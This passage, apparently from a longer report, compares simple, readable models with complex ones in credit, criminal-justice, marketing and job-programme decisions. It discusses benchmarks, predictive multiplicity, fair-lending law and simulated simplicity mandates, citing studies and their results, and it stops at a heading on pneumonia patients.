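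*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a benchmark called BeyondArena, which includes a relatively noisy dataset about used cars named "kick". The foundation model TabPFN-2.6 had a test error of 0.228 on this dataset, and a blend of tuned models from CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, had 0.230. The scores varied by about 0.03 between test splits, so this is a tie. A linear model had an error of 0.249. The safest reading of the evidence is that foundation models gain little on weak-signal data because no method has much to gain there. There is no good evidence that they do worse than older methods.

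TabArena splits its records at random, while a lender trains a model on past loans and uses it on future ones. BeyondArena includes datasets where the test records come from a later period or from a group, such as a hospital, that is missing from the training records. Prior Labs reports that conventional neural networks, tuned and blended, still beat TabPFN-3.5 on those datasets and on very large tables, though the gap disappears on tables with at most 100,000 rows. Across all of BeyondArena, Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 279 Elo points, about half its lead on TabArena. The leaderboard has no entry for the EBM, so the size of its loss under these more realistic conditions is unknown.

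### What average accuracy leaves out

AUC summarises how a model ranks all applicants, but a lender acts at one cut-off. On Krishnamoorthy's real datasets, RuleFit was only 0.9 points behind LightGBM in AUC but 4.9 points behind in F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags. The bigger gap may come partly from a badly chosen cut-off, which a developer could fix. Still, two models with the same AUC may not make equally good decisions. Neither measure accounts for the harm a mistake does, so one that leaves someone without a home counts the same as one that loses a shop the price of a coupon.

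Benchmarks also give every method the same fixed table, so they leave out any gain from finding and correcting faults in the data, as analysts did in the New York power-grid project. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they test methods without reworking the inputs in this way, and that doing so could change the ranking. A leaderboard therefore does not measure the advantage of an EBM that helps somebody notice that a code of −7 means "no inquiries" over a foundation model in which the same mistake stays hidden.

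Average scores also don't show which groups bear the errors. TabArena is particularly uninformative about this because it excludes datasets that raise obvious ethical concerns, so it probably lacks some of the decisions that worry supervisors most. Suppose a lender with 10,000 applicants switches to a simpler model and loses half a percentage point of accuracy, or 50 extra mistakes. If the mistakes are spread evenly, every group loses half a point. If they all fall on a minority of 1,000 applicants, that group loses five points and everyone else loses nothing. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

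## Fairness when many models are equally accurate

If a simpler model's extra mistakes all fall on one group, that group's loss of accuracy is the overall loss divided by its share of the population. An overall loss of one percentage point would mean a loss of 20 points for a group that makes up 5 percent of applicants, so the smallest groups can lose the most accuracy.

Two models can differ this much even when their overall accuracy is exactly the same. Among 10,000 applicants, a simple rule could make 100 more mistakes than the black box on the 500 people in that group and 100 fewer on everyone else. The lender's tests might not reveal the difference, because a test set of 1,000 cases would include only about 50 members of the group, and an error rate of 20 percent measured on 50 people has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

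These are worst cases. If equally accurate models can treat a group very differently, a developer may also be able to pick one that treats it well. Whether this is realistic depends on how much the models in a Rashomon set differ in practice.

### How far near-equal models disagree

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When they give one person different yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time can disagree about at most 10 percent of people. On noisy problems, where a good model may be wrong a third of the time, the limit is about two thirds. Rudin credits noise for the existence of accurate simple models, but the same noise also allows those models to disagree about more people.

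In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about whether someone will be re-arrested or fail to appear in court. For each of eight sets of American criminal-justice records, they found the most accurate linear model and searched for others whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. Depending on the dataset, between 4 and 53 percent of people received a different prediction from at least one of these other models than from the most accurate one.

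One of the datasets covers Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-arrest. The best linear model made wrong predictions for 32.7 percent of them. Models with nearly the same accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 44 percent, and replacing the best model with just one of these could change the prediction for 17 percent. In a related dataset on violent re-arrest, the prediction depended on which of the near-equal models was used for 72.9 percent of African-American defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants.

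Comparing only the models' yes-or-no predictions can hide some of their disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other at 40 percent. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge that person very different amounts depending on which model it used.

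Conflicting predictions for individuals could still cancel out across a group. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, measured the group gaps on the Florida records. They considered logistic regressions that use only a defendant's age and number of prior offences and perform within 1 percent of COMPAS, and found the smallest and largest racial gaps in average risk score that these models could produce. The table gives each gap in points on a 100-point scale, calculated as the average for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants.

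| Defendants compared | Smallest value | Largest value | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Those who reoffended | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

COMPAS, which draws on up to 137 inputs, had a larger gap than any of the two-input models on all three measures. This is a good example of a simple model that improves fairness without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because COMPAS may be far from the best complex model for these defendants. The records also leave out people who stayed in jail.

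The table also shows that using a simple model doesn't make the outcome fair. A developer who stopped at the first good model could have ended up anywhere in an 18-point range on the first measure. None of these models removed the gap among people who did not reoffend. To close it, a developer would have to accept a less accurate model, try other inputs, or try another type of model.

### The legal test for a fairer alternative

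American discrimination law has a test for this situation. A plaintiff first shows that a policy has a disparate impact, such as a lower approval rate for women. The company can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a policy a less discriminatory alternative.

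Gillis, Meursault and Ustun note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024) that lending cases rarely reach this last step, so there is little case law on it. In employment cases, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment commission has suggested "comparably effective". A simple scorecard that is half a point less accurate than a black box might count as comparably effective but not equally effective.

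*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* also argues that the company should have to look for alternatives itself, because a model is hardly "necessary" if the company could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. Model multiplicity strengthens this argument, since such alternatives will often exist. The company is also better placed to search than a rejected applicant, who has neither the model nor the data.

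The federal government has since moved away from disparate impact. According to NCLC, the text that applied disparate impact to credit had been in Regulation B since 1977. An executive order of 23 April 2025 told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then deleted the text from Regulation B and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, though intentional discrimination remains illegal. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, but Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

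The test still applies elsewhere. The Supreme Court recognises disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, as the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine notes. Courts decide whether the credit statute itself allows such claims, and they have consistently found that it does, according to Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) in *The Fair Lending Model*. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reported.

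The loss of federal supervision probably matters more than the surviving right to sue. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. Lenders searched for fairer models mainly because they expected examiners to ask whether they had, and worried less about lawsuits. One lawyer at a lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review."

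Even under supervision, most of the searches were modest. Firms usually removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the gap narrowed. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Many firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy. A vendor said that modellers often argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, while another interviewee noted that firms may let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. The staff who built models often could not see applicants' race or the results of the discrimination tests, because firms feared that using such data would count as discrimination. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

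### What a better search can find

Gillis and colleagues designed a more thorough search. It searches every possible linear model for the one with the smallest gap between groups, without raising the share of good borrowers the lender refuses or the share of bad borrowers it approves. If no linear model qualifies, the program can prove it, and a lender could use that result in its defence.

They ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of original model and three sets of market conditions. Every audit found a less discriminatory model. On the FICO loan records, the rate at which a logistic regression refused creditworthy applicants differed by 13.9 percentage points between those with short credit files and the rest. The search found a model that reduced the difference to 3.3 points and made slightly fewer errors of both kinds.

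These gains were measured on the same records that the program searched. When the researchers checked the new models on fresh records, the gains held in 15 of the 18 audits. The smallest dataset, which covers 1,000 German borrowers, shows why this check is necessary. The search used only about 200 of them. In one audit, the original model refused 36.2 percent of the good borrowers in that group, and the alternative refused none. An improvement that large probably means that the program had partly fitted the quirks of those 200 people.

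Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that this problem affects any legal test based only on past records. A rule could memorise which people in one dataset repaid and approve only them, while approving everyone in a second dataset. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. They conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new cases, partly by considering its complexity. A plaintiff would therefore find this easier to show for a scorecard than for a large neural network.

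Laufer and colleagues also examine the defence that accuracy makes a gap in approval rates unavoidable. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, 80 of the 100 people in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, which leaves a 20-point gap. Closing it takes at least 20 mistakes, such as refusing 20 good borrowers from group A, so the most accurate rule with equal approval rates is right 90 percent of the time. The lender's model was right only 78 percent of the time, so in principle the lender could equalise approval rates and also become more accurate. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It refutes the argument that no fairer alternative could exist, but it doesn't show that a lender could build one, because the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of who will repay.

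Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general. Laufer and colleagues show that this is a poor reason not to search, because a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the best one. A real lender has less information, because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. In a partly simulated test on 7,414 Australian loan applications, Coston and colleagues found that checking models only on funded applicants made the gaps between groups look smaller than they were.

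### Whether simplicity narrows the choice

A simplicity requirement can't give a lender more models to choose from. A lender that may use any model can still use a scorecard, so the smallest gap it could achieve without the requirement is never larger than the smallest gap it could achieve with it. Requiring accuracy close to the black box's narrows the choice further. Suppose the black box is wrong 20 percent of the time and the lender will accept an alternative that is wrong up to 21 percent of the time. If the most accurate scorecard is wrong 20.8 percent of the time, only scorecards within 0.2 percentage points of it qualify. If it is wrong 21.5 percent of the time, no scorecard qualifies.

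The audits by Gillis and colleagues include a case of this kind. Their program found fairer linear models to replace random forests on the FICO and income records. On the German records, it found one only after they loosened the accuracy conditions, and they took this as proof that no fairer linear model met the original conditions. Blattner and colleagues test the effect of restricting models to simple forms more directly in a lending experiment, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem describes it abstractly.

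Rudin and colleagues make the opposite case, focusing on how to find the fair model. Programs like TreeFARMS now exist for sparse additive models and scorecards as well as small trees, and they often finish within minutes. Once a developer has the list of equally accurate models, a simple loop can compute the group gap for each and return the model with the smallest gap. If a regulator later prefers another measure of fairness, the developer can rerun the loop without training new models. Rudin and colleagues don't report how much this shrinks the gaps, so their argument is mainly about convenience and completeness.

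Marx and colleagues provide some evidence that it matters whether a search considers every good model or only a sample. Besides their exact search, they trained 1,100 linear models with standard software by varying its settings. In that sample, only 10 percent of the Florida defendants had conflicting predictions, compared with 44 percent in the exact search. Anyone looking for a fair model in the sample would have missed most of the variety. Black boxes can only be sampled, because listing every good one is infeasible.

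Experiments by Laufer and colleagues had mixed results. They retrained each type of model on 100 random resamples of the data, picked the version with the smallest gap, and tested it on new records. On American income records, the chosen logistic regression had a gap 1.7 points smaller than the average version but scored 1.9 points lower on their measure of usefulness. The chosen random forest had a gap 1.0 point smaller and scored 1.2 points higher. The search was more reliable for the logistic regression. The chosen version also had the smallest gap on new records 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the random forest. Before any search, the random forest was the most useful model on both datasets and had the largest gap.

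None of these studies compares a complete list of simple models with an equally thorough search among complex ones, using the same data and tolerance. A thorough search of the larger set should find the fairer model, if it is feasible. But the interviews suggest that most lenders only drop one input at a time, and a complete list of small trees might well contain a fairer model than that method finds.

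This is a better argument for listing simple models than for requiring them. A lender can make the list without a mandate and keep its black-box model if nothing on the list is good enough. A mandate by itself doesn't make the lender choose the fairest model on the list. A duty to search for fairer models would address the problem more directly, and it could require at least a complete search of the simple ones.

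### Readable rules for some people

Some developers use hybrid models, which apply a short list of readable rules to the people who fit them and send everyone else to a black box. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) give an example for the Florida records. Their model predicts no re-arrest for people aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes, and re-arrest for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest decides all other cases.

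No defendant under 24 fits any of these rules, so they all get black-box decisions. The study measures this kind of inequality by calculating the share of each group covered by readable rules, then subtracting the lowest share from the highest. If the rules covered 60 percent of older defendants and none of the youngest, the difference would be 60 percentage points.

The researchers used four methods to train thousands of hybrid models on the Florida records and two sets of American census data. In nearly every setting, they found that how often people got a readable rule differed substantially by age, gender or race. In several cases the difference approached 100 percentage points, with one group almost always getting a readable rule and another almost never getting one. The differences were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one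 method, African-American defendants were generally less likely than others to get a readable decision.

A readable decision can still be unfavourable. In the example, the rule predicts re-arrest for a 27-year-old with six prior crimes. But unequal access to readable decisions matters under laws that entitle everyone to an explanation, because one group can read the actual rule while the other must rely on a post-hoc account of a random forest.

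The inequality was fairly easy to reduce. Limiting the difference to at most 5 points during training shrank the differences on new records and barely changed accuracy. In many cases the predictions also became more equal between groups. But the limit did little for individuals whose treatment depended on which of several almost equally accurate models the developer happened to use. One model would give such a person a readable rule, while another would send them to the black box.

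### Arbitrary choices between readable models

The same problem arises when every candidate model is readable. The short FICO tree refused an applicant whom the slightly longer tree approved. The short tree fully and accurately explains the refusal, but not why the lender used that tree. Marx and colleagues give a similar example with two linear models for the Florida records. Both are wrong about 32.7 percent of the training cases and 33.4 percent of the test cases, yet they make different predictions for one defendant. The weight for being 25 or younger is 0.5 in the first model and 10.3 in the second. Anyone can read these weights, but they don't explain why youth should count for so little or so much.

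Some arbitrariness is unavoidable, since any cut-off separates people who are nearly identical. The choice between near-equal models would matter little if they disagreed only about borderline cases, but a conflict rate of 44 percent is hard to attribute to those cases alone.

An unsuitable type of simple model can also cause equally accurate models to disagree. In the earlier example, borrowers default if they have a new job or a new mortgage but not both. A linear model can be right about at most three of the four combinations. Four such models exist, each wrong about a different combination, and any two of them disagree about half of the borrowers. Marx and colleagues use this pattern to show that every person's result can depend on the choice of model. A tree with two levels of questions gets all the borrowers right, so any equally accurate model would agree with it. A mandate that allowed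 points scorecards but no trees would force the lender to choose which group to misjudge.

Marx and colleagues want developers to report the share of people with conflicting predictions alongside the error rate, so that those affected can contest the choice of model. Exact figures are easiest to get for small models, which is an advantage of simplicity. Selecting for fairness among nearly equally accurate models can still leave many to choose from. When the researchers searched these models for the smallest racial difference in accuracy, 102 were within one percent of the best on that measure.

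Another option is to give people with conflicting predictions the favourable result. A lender that did this would approve more people than it would using any one of its models, and would have more defaults as a result. It could also decide by a vote of all the good models, but a combination of perhaps hundreds of models is no longer a simple rule. Some methods, including the one by Coston and colleagues, pick a model at random for each decision. Gillis and colleagues object that a refused applicant could then reapply until the lender happened to pick a model that approved them. The last suggestion from Marx and colleagues is to use no model where conflicts are common, which returns the decision to a judge or loan officer who may be no more consistent.

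## Simulated simplicity mandates in lending, marketing and job placement

No major explanation law forces lenders to replace a complex model with a simple rule, so nobody can observe the effects of such a mandate directly. Researchers can simulate one by fitting a simple and a complex model to the same real records and comparing their decisions. The simple rule performs worse in most of these simulations, though often only slightly. Fairness results vary more, mainly because a complex model narrows the gap between groups only if somebody makes its developer aim for that.

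### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner and colleagues start with a regulator and a lender. Both want accurate predictions of repayment, but the regulator also wants, for example, a smaller gap between minority applicants and others. The lender's model is too large for the regulator to read, so she sees only a summary, a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. She can require particular weights in that regression, but the lender decides everything the summary leaves out. She could instead allow only models as small as the summary, so that she can see and control the whole model.

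Suppose four kinds of applicant are equally common. Few minority applicants own homes, so the regulator wants lower scores for owners and higher scores for renters.

| Applicant | Lender's predicted repayment | Regulator's ideal, mild concern | Regulator's ideal, strong concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, owns home | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Steady job, rents | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| No steady job, owns home | 75% | 70% | 65% |
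| No steady job, rents | 50% | 55% | 60% |

A rule that uses only whether an applicant has a steady job gives 87.5 percent to those who do and 62.5 percent to those who don't. Whether the regulator's concern is mild or strong, this rule misses her ideal by 2.5 points for half the applicants and 7.5 points for the other half, so the average squared miss is about 31.

Now suppose she allows the complex model and checks the average score by job status. The lender can submit its preferred model unchanged because its averages, 87.5 and 62.5 percent, match her ideal. Every score then misses her ideal by 5 points if her concern is mild (an average squared miss of 25) and by 10 points if it is strong (an average squared miss of 100). With this check, she should allow the complex model if her concern is mild and insist on the simple rule if it is strong.

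She does much better by checking the average scores of homeowners and renters. The lender's most accurate way to comply is then to lower every owner's score and raise every renter's by exactly the amount she wants, so she gets the ideal result in both cases.

The general condition compares the same two misses. If f is the lender's most accurate prediction and f* is the regulator's ideal, allowing the complex model is better for her when

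smallest squared error in describing f − f* with the summary's variables < smallest squared error in describing f* with the simple rule's variables

Allowing only simple models is better when the regulator's ideal rule is easier to describe in a few terms than her conflict with the lender.

Blattner and colleagues also show that simplifying a model can create a conflict where there was none. Suppose a hospital buys a test-ordering model from a vendor, and both agree on how likely each patient is to be ill. If the model uses every relevant fact, they have no reason to disagree about it. But if it uses only blood pressure, it has to average over patients with and without heart disease. The right average depends on how many patients have heart disease, so the vendor's average may be wrong for the hospital.

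The theory favors complex models in two ways. It assumes the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, so it leaves out the noise that Rudin bases her argument on. It also treats control as the only benefit of simplicity, so it doesn't count the benefit of a readable model helping people find mistakes.

### The credit-bureau test

Blattner and colleagues tried the two policies on the credit-bureau files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within two years. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the regulator's summary of the complex model also used five. The researchers trained the models on 80 percent of the files and tested them on the rest. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and assumed the lender would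 approve anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained lender | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

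The general explanation describes the model using variables that predict repayment well, such as the share of a person's accounts that were ever delinquent. The targeted explanation uses variables that predict minority status, such as the average credit limit on the person's cards. In both cases, the regulator sets the weights that the lender's summary must show. Under the general explanation, for example, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of accounts ever delinquent raises a person's predicted risk by 1.1 points less than the lender would have liked.

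The complex model with a targeted explanation approves both groups at almost the same rate and is more accurate than either five-variable model. This is good evidence for the policy the researchers favour. But meeting the regulator's demand removes more than half of the complex model's accuracy advantage over the lender's five-variable rule.

In Blattner and colleagues' results table, the five-variable models reduce the gap from 4.5 points to 1.8, or to 1.0 if the regulator chooses the model. That is a reduction of between 60 and 80 percent. Their introduction understates this by saying that a very simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point. Measured by average scores, the gap is slightly smaller under the regulator's five-variable model than under the complex model with the targeted explanation. The unconstrained complex model is the least equal in the table.

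In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whom card companies had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in a downturn and none in normal times. In the simulated downturn, the five-variable models accepted about 68 percent of the people who defaulted. The complex model accepted 65 percent when unconstrained and 63 percent with a targeted explanation. Simple rules therefore made lending less safe here, though the assumption about rejected applicants is artificial. In normal times, the complex model with a targeted explanation was less accurate, with a squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.104 for the five-variable model the lender would have picked.

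### The price of a one-sentence rule

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated the cost of a stricter requirement, under which a company must be able to state its entire rule in one sentence. Zhang used data from a retailer of electronics and other durable goods, which mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December 2003. Because the mailing was random, Zhang could estimate the profit from any targeting rule by keeping only the households whose random assignment matched the rule and doubling their profits to account for the rest.

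To build the sentence, a program turned the customers' purchase histories into yes-or-no clauses and picked the most profitable one. It then added the best second clause, and then the best third. The rule sends a coupon to customers who bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years but did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

| Targeting rule | Profit per household |
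|---|---|
| Best black box (a neural network) | $3.03 |
| One sentence, learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Causal forest, another black box | $2.78 |
| One sentence, simplified from the neural network | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

Targeting with the sentence earned 7.5 percent less than targeting with the neural network and 16 percent more than mailing everyone, so it kept about 62 percent of the gain from targeting. Each estimate has a standard error of roughly 25 cents, and Zhang reports that the 23-cent loss is not statistically significant, so the true cost of explanation in this trial could be zero or twice that amount.

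The network and the sentence produced similar profits, and each selected about 18 percent of households for a coupon. But only a third of the households selected by the network were also selected by the sentence.

Zhang recommends learning the sentence from the data instead of simplifying a black box, because the simplified version can inherit the black box's mistakes. On the records used to choose it, a sentence chosen for profit earns at least as much as one chosen to imitate another model, but that doesn't guarantee higher profits from new customers. The comparison also favoured direct learning because the simplified sentence and the network it imitated each used only half the training data. In the benchmark on 90 datasets, by contrast, small models became slightly more accurate when they learned from a black box's predictions.

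Zhang then asks whether a company would comply with a law that required such sentences. A company with 10 million customers would lose $2.3 million a month by complying. If a violation carried a fine of about $20 million and a 10 percent chance of enforcement, the expected fine would be $2 million, so the company might take the risk. This calculation relies on a very strict reading of the GDPR. It also compares a monthly loss with a fine the company might pay only once.

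The trial measured profit, not fairness. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang says that transparency and fairness are not directly linked, and that a simple rule can sometimes discriminate more than a complex one. Zhang also expects the effect of accurate targeting on customers to depend on competition. It can lead to better offers when companies compete, but a monopolist can use it to charge each customer as much as possible.

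### Job programmes in Switzerland

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) measures both the performance and the fairness of simulated rules for assigning unemployed people to programmes such as vocational training or computer courses. It uses records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The outcome is the number of months each person worked in the 31 months after the programme started. The simple rule is a shallow decision tree that splits people by age, past earnings and whether they have a degree.

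The last column below is Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the assigned programme is associated with gender and nationality, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Rule | Months in work | Association with gender and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black box, corrected for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree | 17.88 | 0.266 |
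| Tree, corrected for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

Bearth and colleagues conclude that interpretability and fairness reduce time in work relatively little here. The tree yields 0.29 fewer months of work per person than the black box, or about nine days. But it yields less than half a day more than sending everyone to a computer course. The loss was small because choosing a programme for each person added only about nine days of work in the first place, and the tree lost nearly all of that gain. Zhang's sentence kept a much larger share of the gain.

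Before correction, the tree was also much less fair than the black box by this measure, even though it could not use gender or nationality. Age, earnings and degrees differ between the groups, and a tree with so few questions can move large blocks of people from one programme to another. When the researchers let the tree use gender and nationality directly, the association rose to 0.459.

The correction replaces each person's age, earnings and degree status with a rank within their own group, such as Swiss women or foreign men. The ranks are then converted back into ordinary numbers so that people can read the tree. This produces a separate tree for each of the four groups, with different earnings cut-offs, and a lottery for some people who fall exactly on a cut-off. Two people with identical records can therefore get different programmes because of their gender or nationality. A caseworker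 might find this hard to defend, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's improved rules have the same feature.

The corrected black box did better than the corrected tree on both measures. But the study appears to score each rule with the same estimates the black box uses to pick programmes, which would make the black box look better than it is. The simulations also ignore limits on programme places. Caseworkers sent only a quarter of people to any programme and 1.4 percent to computer courses, while all the simulated rules give everyone a place. The advantage of more than three months over the caseworkers is therefore not a realistic forecast.

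### When complex models widen the gap

Other research suggests that complex credit models can hurt disadvantaged borrowers. Blattner and colleagues cite *Predictably Unequal?*, a 2022 paper by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, as finding that algorithmic underwriting can reduce these borrowers' approval rates. A likely reason is that a flexible model separates people whom a simple one scores the same, as reading the essays did in the college example.

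*Credit Scores* (2024) finds that conventional credit scores misclassify many borrowers and are biased against those who are young, poor or, in most cases, from a minority. A more accurate machine-learning model would rank these borrowers higher. The paper presents this as a challenge to *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), which attributes more of the problem to the data. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used score predicted default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. These applicants' credit records may contain less information about whether they will repay, which no algorithm can fully make up for.

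Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a wider approval gap with a more complex model and then reduced the gap. The study used 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe and compared approval rates by dividing the disadvantaged group's rate by everyone else's. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67, so if it approved 60 percent of other applicants, it would approve about 40 percent of the disadvantaged group. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58, so at the same 60 percent rate for other applicants, it would approve about 35 percent of the disadvantaged group.

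Alcarva then tried adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model during training if a second model can predict people's group from its output. This raised the ratio to 0.84, or about 50 percent of the group, with an AUC of 0.765. The corrected model is fairer and more accurate than the plain logistic regression. Reweighting, which changes how much each past record counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. A lender can reweight the records for a logistic regression just as easily, so the more useful comparison is between a corrected complex model and a corrected simple one.

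### Better data and more complex models

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) report in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that accuracy and fairness improved together, which might seem to support using complex models. They used records of 26 million sales to study how American counties estimate home values for property tax. Owners of cheap homes usually pay a larger share of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive ones, and a model counts as fairer if it reduces this gap.

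Missing information is a major cause of unfair property taxes. Suppose two homes have the same floor area, age and number of storeys, but one sells for $100,000 and the other for $300,000. A model given only those three facts values both at $200,000. With a 1 percent tax, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2 percent of the cheap home's price but only 0.67 percent of the expensive one's. Adding a fact that distinguishes the homes would make the estimates more accurate and the tax fairer.

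Smith and colleagues tested this by comparing a linear model that used three facts about each home with one that used up to 12 more. Results changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both accuracy and fairness improved in 907 of them. They then added census data on neighbourhoods to a random forest. This changed results significantly in 238 counties, and both accuracy and fairness improved in 229 of them.

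Both experiments compare models of the same type, so the gains come from better data, not a more complex form of model. The experiments are still evidence against very short rules, because limiting any model to three inputs discards data, but not against readable models in general, since people can read a linear model with 15 inputs one part at a time.

Fairness and accuracy are also easier to reconcile in property tax than in lending. If every estimate equals the sale price, the tax is exactly proportional to value, but a lender that predicts every default correctly may still approve one group far more often than another.

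The property-tax study also includes some evidence that the need to explain a model can discourage its use even without a mandate. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of assessors' offices in which only 16 percent used statistical valuation models. About one in four said that the difficulty of explaining predictions to taxpayers was a barrier, although the most common reason for not using the models was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well.

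### Who makes the model fair

Three of the studies allow a comparison between a simple model, a complex model with no fairness requirement, and a complex model with one.

| Study and measure | Simple | Complex, no requirement | Complex, with requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and colleagues: approval gap in points | 1.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Alcarva: ratio of approval rates (1 is equal) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
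| Bearth and colleagues: association with group (0 is none) | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The complex model with a fairness requirement is the most equal in every row. But a lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose it, and in both lending studies the complex model such a lender would choose is less equal than the simple one. The first row suggests that if a government lifted a simplicity mandate without adding a fairness requirement, the approval gap could more than double.

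A simplicity mandate can therefore protect a disadvantaged group by accident, because it stops the lender from using some of the variables that separate the groups. But this protection is unreliable. The Swiss tree used only three facts, none of them gender or nationality, and still divided people by group far more than the black box did.

The requirement can also apply to a simple model. The regulator's own five-variable model had an approval gap of 1.0 point, and the corrected Swiss tree had an association of 0.077. Each was more equal than the unconstrained complex model in the same study, but less equal than the corrected complex model. A regulator that can audit complex models has good reason to allow them. One that lacks the staff or legal power to audit them may get fairer results from a simple model chosen for fairness, with some loss of accuracy.

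### How crude the simple models were

Most of these studies compare a complex model with a very small one, and none includes an EBM, which matters most for the credit-bureau test. When Blattner and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear model to all 518 variables, its squared error was 0.0959 and its AUC 0.860, compared with 0.0934 and 0.867 for the boosted trees. About 85 percent of the five-variable model's lost accuracy therefore came from discarding 513 variables, not from its linear form. Nobody could work through 518 weights by hand, but an additive model with 20 or 30 well-chosen inputs might recover much of the accuracy and remain readable. The researchers repeated their test with ten and twenty variables and still preferred the complex model with an explanation, but the simple models were again linear.

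The other comparisons have similar problems. The Swiss black box used a wide range of personal characteristics while the tree used only three, so the nine-day loss reflects both fewer inputs and a simpler form. Zhang chose single sentences as the strictest case, and a program that adds one clause at a time can miss the best sentence. Alcarva's logistic regression is a more realistic alternative, since many lenders already use one, but it can't fit a curve or combine inputs unless the developer adds those features.

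Blattner and colleagues also tried a regression with a single input, a commercial credit score. Its squared error was 0.1031, lower than that of either five-variable model and equal to that of the complex model with the targeted explanation. A lender that had to use a very short rule might therefore do best to base it on a purchased credit score, but applicants would still need an explanation of that score.

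## Safety and fairness in medicine, courts and air traffic

The simulated mandates measure how much accuracy a simple rule loses, but not the mistakes people catch by reading it. Cases from practice can show both. In medicine, a readable model exposed a fault that could have killed patients, but a readable X-ray grade seems to have hidden a physical cause of pain in Black patients. In American courts, rules with two or three inputs predict about as well as much larger models. In air traffic, engineers designed a computed table to replace hand-written rules because it did better in simulations.

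### Pneumonia patients with asthma

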